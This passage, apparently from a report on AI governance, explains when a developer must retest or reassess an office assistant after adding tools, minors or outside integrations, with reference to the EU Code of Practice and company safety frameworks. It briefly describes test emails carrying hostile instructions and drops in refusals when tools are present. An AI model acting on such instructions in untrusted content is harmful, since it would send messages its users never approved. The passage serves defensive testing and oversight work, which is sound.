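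The limit also applies only to the mix of tasks the developer tested. If the trials consist of routine office work, the limit doesn't cover harm from a user who tries to misuse the assistant or from an outsider who emails it.

Large changes are much easier to detect. If unsafe actions rose from 3% of runs to 10%, a comparison with about 190 runs in each configuration would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% with the same reliability would take about 23,500 runs in each. A test with a few hundred prompts can therefore detect drops in refusals as large as those in the studies above, but it would probably miss a doubling of a rare but serious error.

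### A procedure for testing new tools

For the office assistant, a retest could go as follows:

1. Copy the real configuration. The developer takes the tools, their descriptions and the permissions from the customer's inventory, and uses the same system prompt, filters and software versions. It connects the tools to test accounts, such as a mailbox of invented messages and a bank account that holds no money.

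2. Check what the agent can reach. Before the first run, a tester tries to open outside websites and other people's files from inside the test environment, and compares the result with the inventory. After its incident, the UK AI Security Institute concluded that evaluators should justify internet access case by case, watch runs live and block actions that go beyond the task. A developer can follow the same rules.

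3. Write the tasks and set the pass mark. The tasks should include plainly harmful requests, borderline ones, and everyday work that a company rule limits, such as a payment above an employee's allowance. Harmless tasks are needed as well, to show whether the assistant still uses its tools.

4. Add untrusted content. The test mailbox and web pages should cover the same subjects as the tasks, and some should contain instructions from someone other than the user. Those instructions can ask for something harmless that the testers can easily detect. What matters is whether the assistant acts on them without the user's approval.

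5. Run the earlier configuration alongside the new one. The developer gives the same tasks to the assistant as it was at launch, to a version that can see the new tools but has instructions to answer in prose, and to the full new version. It runs the launch version twice to measure ordinary variation. If that version also does worse than it did at launch, the model or the scoring has probably changed too, and the tools aren't the only cause.

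6. Score what the assistant does. TechInformed's *AI agents need security tests based on actions not answers* reports a proposal to measure safety across tool calls, changes to memory, the files an agent produces and the lasting state of the system. The developer should count attempted and completed actions separately, and report harmful actions both per run and per run in which the assistant used a tool.

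7. Include the approval step at its measured strength. If the assistant drafts a harmful message in 1% of runs and staff catch 8 out of 10 such drafts, about 0.2% of runs still send one. A tester who rejects every bad draft would hide this.

8. Keep the tasks and results together with the exact list of tools. When the customer replaces one mailbox tool with another, the developer can run the same tasks again with only that tool changed, and any difference larger than the ordinary variation probably comes from the new tool.

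## Deciding whether a change calls for a new assessment

A developer needs triggers, which are specified events or measured values that require someone to review or repeat the safety assessment. It would never finish if it repeated the whole assessment every time a customer connected a tool, but waiting for evidence of harm would mean acting too late. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes such triggers.

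### Triggers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that stem from the models' advanced capabilities. The European Commission released the Code in July 2025 as one way to meet these duties. The Code's chapter on safety and security, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has ten commitments divided into numbered measures.

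Before releasing a model, a provider (the Act's word for the developer) sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, the provider explains its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems (Measure 7.3), justifies accepting the remaining risks, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail (Measure 7.2). These assumptions and conditions could serve as the first column of an assumption register. The Code doesn't require a metric, a limit or an owner for each, so a provider could list "much wider use by agents" without deciding how to detect it.

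The provider's tests have to match the model's expected use, including the tools. The provider must consider the integrations it plans and those it knows exist for similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of its own model. If users of a rival's model already connect it to their calendars through unofficial MCP servers, a provider can't easily justify testing its own model only in chat.

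Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release. The Code's examples include collecting user feedback, watching public forums and software repositories for patterns of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A provider has to monitor its model in its own products. The Code has no equally firm rule for other companies' products, and the provider has to document only the integrations it knows about. A provider that sells through resellers and asks few questions therefore has less to document.

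Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses in advance. It can define these points by time, computing power, user access or affordances (what a model's setting lets it do).

Measure 7.6 states when the provider must update the Model Report. It has to do so when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. The Code's examples of such grounds include:

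- One of the conditions that the provider listed under Measure 7.2 has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance because it has access to more tools.
- Its use, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

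Because the examples include changes to tools, use and integrations, a provider may have to update its report even if the model's weights haven't changed. Material changes that the provider expects also count, so it can't wait for a planned integration to go live before updating the report.

The deadline depends on who caused the change. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it has to complete a full assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem.

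A new tool may or may not count as a deliberate change by the provider. The Code's glossary treats a model with access to different tools as a different version of that model. A provider that adds a mailbox tool to its own chatbot has therefore probably made a deliberate change, and if the tool materially undermines its justification, it has to finish the assessment before adding the tool. If a user connects an outside mailbox server, the provider has made no change and has a reasonable time to finish any assessment that is needed. Opening a chatbot to 13-year-olds is harder to classify, because the provider acts deliberately but changes the audience rather than the model.

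The Code doesn't say how long a reasonable time is, but other provisions give an idea. Evaluation teams should have at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and test methods, so an update that needs new tests will take a month or more. Incident reports are due much sooner. A provider has ten days to report a death in which it suspects its model was involved, and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

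People go on using the model while the provider tests it again. Measure 4.2 allows a provider to keep a model on the market only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it can't determine this, or foresees that it soon won't be able to, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again. It's less clear what the provider must do while the old justification is in doubt and there is no new one. A careful provider would restrict the affected use straight away, but another could cite the reasonable time in Measure 7.6 and carry on.

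### What the Code leaves out

The AI Act is binding, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can show they comply with it without following the Code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information and access to models, and to order recalls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may also influence norms outside Europe.

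The chapter applies to few companies. When its chairs drafted it, they assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years. The hypothetical developer of the office assistant trained a much smaller model, so neither the Code nor the duties behind it apply to that developer.

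The glossary defines more than 30 terms, but not "materially". Suppose the share of a model's conversations in which it can send email grows from 2% to 4% in a quarter. One provider could describe this as a doubling and another as a rise of two percentage points, and each provider is the first to judge whether a change to its own model is material. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, but it may not know about the change until the provider reports it.

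Providers have to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip the update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed. This exception doesn't mention use or integrations, so a provider whose model had gained millions of teenage users but no new tools might claim it. The provider would still have to update the report if the change in users materially undermined the report's justification.

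The Code covers harm to individual minors only indirectly. Every provider must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health and risks from child sexual abuse material. But to count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. A talking toy bear that tells a five-year-old where to find matches would be unlikely to qualify, because much weaker models could do the same.

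A serious incident is another ground for updating the Model Report. For example, if a provider suspects that its model contributed to a teenager's death, it has to report the death and investigate the causes. But this applies only after someone has been seriously harmed. And because the update concerns systemic risk, a provider could investigate the death thoroughly and still conclude that its justification holds.

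### Company frameworks and California's law

The largest developers have their own policies on severe risks. One of OpenAI's two policies, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers new capabilities that could cause severe harm. It also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning, if they make earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards inapplicable. This wording does not clearly cover changes that users or customers make on their own. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

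In May 2026 OpenAI added a document on its legal duties, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as what OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the EU Code closely but is narrower in several places:

| | EU Code | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose reports need updating | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Models subject to the EU AI Act |
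| Integrations given as a ground for an update | Any AI system | "OpenAI's systems" |
| What the change must do | Materially change use or integrations | Materially increase risk |
| When the six-monthly update can lapse | Capabilities, tendencies and affordances are unchanged | Capabilities are not materially changed |
| Triggers for lighter tests | For example time, user access or affordances | An updated model, or reason to think that the risk profile has changed |

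If users connected many new tools to an unchanged model, its affordances would differ, so the Code's exception from the six-monthly update wouldn't apply. Under the wording of its own framework, OpenAI could decide that no update was due because the model's capabilities hadn't changed. This difference matters less if OpenAI counts tools as part of a model's capabilities, as the results on OSWorld-MCP suggest it should. OpenAI's examples don't include outside products like Kumma, but its general rule could still cover them, since it applies whenever something has materially undermined the basis for accepting a risk.

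The threshold for harm excludes most of the cases that led to changes in ChatGPT. OpenAI defines systemic risk to include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harms to teenagers in separate conversations would not count as a single incident, however many there were. OpenAI does review such harms, as its work on suicide and emotional reliance shows, but under other policies.

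Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Its main instrument is a periodic Risk Report. The report Anthropic published on 14 August covered the company's models and actions from the previous report, in February, to 15 July. Such a report can cover new tools and integrations even without a new model. But a change in late July would have to wait for the next report, and a growing number of lonely teenagers among a model's users would probably never appear in one, because the harm to them isn't catastrophic as the policy defines it.

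Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as reviewers quoted it in 2025, the company can update a safety case based on monitoring after release, but no specific change in users or tools requires it to act.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and issue a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Each developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The law covers catastrophic risks, with the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Because the report is tied to a release, a model that stays the same doesn't need a new report when its users and tools change.

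| Document | Does a change in users, integrations or tools alone trigger a review? |
|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, if it materially undermines the case for accepting a systemic risk |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes, on similar terms, for models subject to the EU AI Act |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Only for significant changes in how OpenAI deploys the model |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The next periodic report can cover it, if it affects catastrophic risk |
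| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Only if the company decides that its monitoring calls for one |
| SB 53 | No |

None of these documents would have required a developer to reassess a chatbot because its users had become younger or had started asking for more personal advice. Developers may do so anyway because of lawsuits, consumer law or their own child safety policies, but they decide for themselves how much change calls for a new assessment.

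### When responsibility moves downstream

The chapter on safety and security covers models, not the products built on them. A separate part of the AI Act deals with high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess whether people qualify for a loan or decide school admissions. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it.

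Under Article 25, another company or organisation becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system in a way that leaves it high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last rule expressly includes general-purpose systems.

Suppose a school buys the office assistant to help teachers with letters and then has it grade pupils' exams. Evaluating learning outcomes is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the school would become the provider of a high-risk system, probably without realising it. The original developer would no longer count as that system's provider, but it would still have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information unless it had clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A contract term that rules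 out grading and hiring therefore protects the developer and warns the customer.

The Act's high-risk duties take effect later than its rules for general-purpose models. Even once they do, Article 25 won't cover many forms of context drift. A chatbot doesn't become high-risk because children talk to it or because somebody connects a mailbox. A shopping assistant that gives a distressed customer bad advice may fall outside both the high-risk rules and the Code, since its purpose isn't on the Act's high-risk list and its failures aren't systemic. For such products, the developer has to rely on its own register and contracts.

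### Could the reviews ever end?

Developers can object that the setting of a popular model changes every day, if only because users keep connecting new tools. If each change called for a review, the setting would change again before the review was finished. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless changes may also start approving changes without checking them, as users do with approval prompts.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical device software that manufacturers retrain after it goes on sale. The agency lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan contains a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application as long as it follows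 the protocol. For example, it could retrain a program that reads scans so that it works with more types of scanner. A new intended use still needs a new application.

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning while in use. Changes that the provider specified and documented at the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

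The office assistant's developer could write a plan of this kind for tools that only search a customer's own documents:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | A customer connects up to three search tools from a tested list |
| Limits | The tools reach only that customer's documents, and the assistant has no tool that can act |
| Test before a tool joins the list | 3,000 varied tasks, some with hostile instructions in the documents, compared with the launch version |
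| Pass mark | No rise in harmful answers beyond the variation between two runs of the launch version |
| Main risk | Fewer refusals when the assistant has read a document on the topic of a harmful request |
| Outside the limits | The connection stays off until the head of security has reviewed it |

With this plan, the developer reviews each tool once instead of each time a customer connects it. To illustrate the possible savings with invented figures, suppose the developer sees 200 changes a month and a full reassessment takes 300 hours. Reassessing after every change would take 60,000 hours a month, the work of about 375 full-time staff. Now suppose 180 of the changes fall within approved limits and need a 15-minute check, 18 need a 20-hour test, and only 2 need a full reassessment. The total is then about 1,000 hours, the work of six or seven people.

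The saving depends heavily on how many changes are really new. With 10 full reassessments instead of 2, the total more than triples. Monitoring also adds overhead, which Constantin puts at about 20% of computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring.

Unlike a medical device manufacturer, which can finish its tests before it changes its software, an AI developer can't postpone a shift in its users until it has finished testing. For such changes, the developer has to set a limit and a response in advance. For example, it could stop opening new accounts for minors once their share reaches 0.6%. The FDA can also reject a manufacturer's plan if its limits are too loose, whereas the office assistant's developer sets its own limits and makes more money if they are loose.

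Small changes can also add up. If a developer ignores any increase in the harm rate below 10% and compares each month only with the month before, ten 5% increases in a row would raise the rate by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without a review. If the developer compared each month with the launch, the second increase would already pass 10%. Tools that were tested separately, such as a search tool and a mail tool, may also be dangerous together. Testing ten tools separately leaves 45 pairs untested. The plan above allows only three tools, none of which can act, to keep the number of combinations small.

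A developer can avoid some reviews by ruling out a use or attaching conditions to it. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that a change to Anthropic's usage policy, which takes effect in November, requires high-risk health, legal and financial uses to involve a person with the authority to change Claude's recommendations. Such a rule narrows what the developer has to justify, but it works only if customers follow it, and the developer has to monitor whether they do.

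The objection applies to unlimited reviews, but not to triggers in general. Advance approval suits recurring changes that the developer can describe and for which a good test exists. It doesn't help when the model reaches an unfamiliar audience or gains a new ability to act.

### Choosing between reweighting, retesting and reassessing

To apply a trigger, the office assistant's developer needs its own definition of a material change. It can start from the claims in its assessment. For each claim, it estimates the lowest and highest harm rates that are plausible after the change, and compares both with the ceiling it has accepted:

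- If even the highest plausible rate is below the ceiling, the developer records the change and carries on.
- If the ceiling lies between the two rates, the developer limits the affected use and runs new tests to narrow the range.
- If even the lowest plausible rate is above the ceiling, the claim is false, and the developer restricts the use until it has changed the product or the claim.

Reweighting old results can provide the range for situations that were already tested, but untested situations need new tests. A full reassessment is needed when the change invalidates the safety argument, so that even better figures for the old claims would no longer show that the product is safe.

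The developer now faces three changes in the same month. A school signs up, a retailer puts the assistant on its website, and employees of several customers connect the assistant to mailboxes from which it can send email.

| Change | Reading in the register | Limit | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| School signs up | 6% of users are under 18 | Under 1% | Head of product |
| Retailer embeds the assistant | 1 outside product | 0 | Head of partnerships |
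| Users connect a mailbox | Tools that can send mail | 0 | Head of security |

### The school

Before the school signed up, the assistant had 10,000 users, 50 of whom were under 18. The school added 60 teachers and 585 pupils, which brought the number of minors to 635 out of 10,645 users. Their share rose from 0.5% to 6% in a day, passing the early-warning level of 0.6%.

The teachers are adults who type questions and read answers, like the staff in the launch tests. They write more letters than most users, which the developer can allow for by reweighting. Suppose letters made up 20% of the launch tests and had a harm rate of 2 per million, while everything else had a rate of 0.75, for an adult average of 1. If half of the teachers' conversations are letters, their rate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 1.4 per million. With only 60 teachers, this has almost no effect on the overall rate,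 so they can keep their accounts.

The pupils are different because the launch tests included no minors at all. With the developer's guess of 20 harmful outcomes per million for minors, the overall rate is

0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 20 = 2.14 per million

which is well above the ceiling of 1.2. The ceiling would still hold if the true rate for minors were no higher than

(1.2 − 0.94) / 0.06 ≈ 4.3 per million

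The developer can't rule out that the rate of harm among pupils exceeds the ceiling of 4.3 per million conversations, so it needs to run new tests. Showing that the rate is lower would take about 700,000 typical conversations with no harmful outcome. The developer would need far fewer if it concentrated on the dangerous ones. Suppose that one in 1,000 pupils' conversations includes a sign of crisis, and that nearly all the serious harm would occur in those. To stay under the ceiling, the assistant could fail in at most 0.43% of them, and about 700 varied crisis conversations without a failure would support the claim that it does.

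This is much stricter than the 95% that Common Sense Media requires for clear crisis disclosures. If the assistant missed 5% of these disclosures and each miss led to harm, the rate of harm would be 50 per million for minors and 3.94 per million overall. Many misses wouldn't lead to harm, but the developer has no evidence on how many. The developer also needs a separate claim about minors, now that it expects some minors to use the assistant.

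In the meantime, the head of product keeps the pupils' accounts closed, which brings the share of minors back to 0.5%. If the pupils kept full access and each held ten conversations a day, they would have 117,000 conversations in the 20 school days that the tests might take. About 2 harmful outcomes would be expected at a rate of 20 per million conversations, and about 12 at a rate of 100 per million. The school could fairly reply that its pupils will use another chatbot instead, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. A small classroom trial with a teacher present would partly answer this objection. The EU Code includes this kind of gradual access among its examples of safeguards, with each step depending on what monitoring has found.

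If the tests go well, the developer can open the accounts with a new limit in the register. If they go badly, it has to improve the assistant for minors or stay out of schools.

### The retailer

The retailer sells kitchen knives and cleaning products, among other things, and wants the assistant to answer shoppers' questions under a name of its own. It has written a new system prompt and left out the report button, so the claim that anyone who gets a harmful answer can report it to the developer is false on the retailer's website. A link to the developer's report form would fix this, which no test of the model could do, and a member of staff can check in a few minutes that the link works.

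The claim about harmful conversations needs new evidence. The new system prompt may change how the assistant answers even familiar requests, so the developer can't just reweight the launch results. It first runs a sample of the launch tests once on the retailer's version and twice on its own version. If the retailer's version does no worse, the launch results give a reasonable first estimate for familiar requests, such as drafting a complaint. The sample is too small to confirm a rate of 1.2 per million, but it would reveal a large drop in refusals.

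Other situations are new, such as a shopper asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a child asking about knives, or someone in distress writing to the shop because its chat window is open. The developer has to test these on the finished website, with the retailer's filters and product pages in place. It doesn't need a full reassessment, because the claims it wants to make are still the right ones and it only lacks evidence that they hold for this product.

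Until then, the retailer can let its own staff try the assistant or limit it to questions about orders and opening hours. The contract should rule out high-risk uses and require the retailer to report any change to the system prompt. If the retailer later used the assistant to rank job applicants, Article 25 would make the retailer the provider of a high-risk system. If the retailer let the assistant issue refunds, the developer would have to reassess it, as it does for the mailbox.

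A change can test well and still increase the total number of harmful outcomes by adding traffic. At 100,000 conversations a day and 1.2 harmful outcomes per million conversations, the developer expects about 44 a year. Adding a website with the same traffic would double that to about 88, even if the rate stayed within its ceiling. Someone at the developer has to decide whether that total is acceptable and, if it isn't, should add a limit on it to the register.

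### The mailbox

The mailbox affects all three claims. The claim about a person acting first is false wherever the assistant can send without approval. The claim about harmful conversations is in doubt because models refuse less when they have tools and hostile instructions can arrive by email. The claim about reporting fails because the person who receives a harmful message may not be a user of the assistant and so may have no report button.

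The developer has to reassess the assistant fully, because more tests on the old claims wouldn't repair this argument. The new assessment needs claims about how often harmful messages go out, how many of them the staff stop, and how an outsider can complain. The procedure for testing new tools supplies much of the evidence.

The developer can choose among several restrictions while this goes on. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 messages a day, 1% of them are harmful or badly wrong, half of all messages go out automatically, and staff catch 8 out of 10 of the bad messages that need their approval.

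| Setting during the reassessment | Bad messages sent a day | Over 20 working days |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 6 | 120 |
| Staff must approve every message | 2 | 40 |
| The assistant can read mail but not send it | 0 | 0 |
| The mailbox is disconnected | 0 | 0 |

Requiring approval is the easiest option to introduce, but it would still let 40 bad messages through, and more if staff grew careless. If the assistant can read email but not send it, a person has to copy and send each draft, as at launch. Staff may still send some bad drafts, and hostile emails can still influence what the assistant writes. Only disconnecting the mailbox restores the conditions the developer assessed.

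The head of security therefore disconnects the model from email. Because the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can remove mail tools from the list of tools the model receives. The block has to cover every tool that can read or send mail, including browsers where employees are logged in to their mail. Some employees may then turn to agents their employer doesn't know about. The developer can reduce that risk by publishing a date for its decision and by letting one customer try a version that can't send mail as soon as the tests with hostile emails are complete.

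The separate reviews of school use and mailbox access won't cover a pupil whose assistant can use a mailbox, because the tests with minors use an assistant without tools and the mailbox tests use adult personas. Even if both sets of tests go well, the developer should keep mail tools off pupils' accounts until it has tested the assistant with minors and mail tools together.
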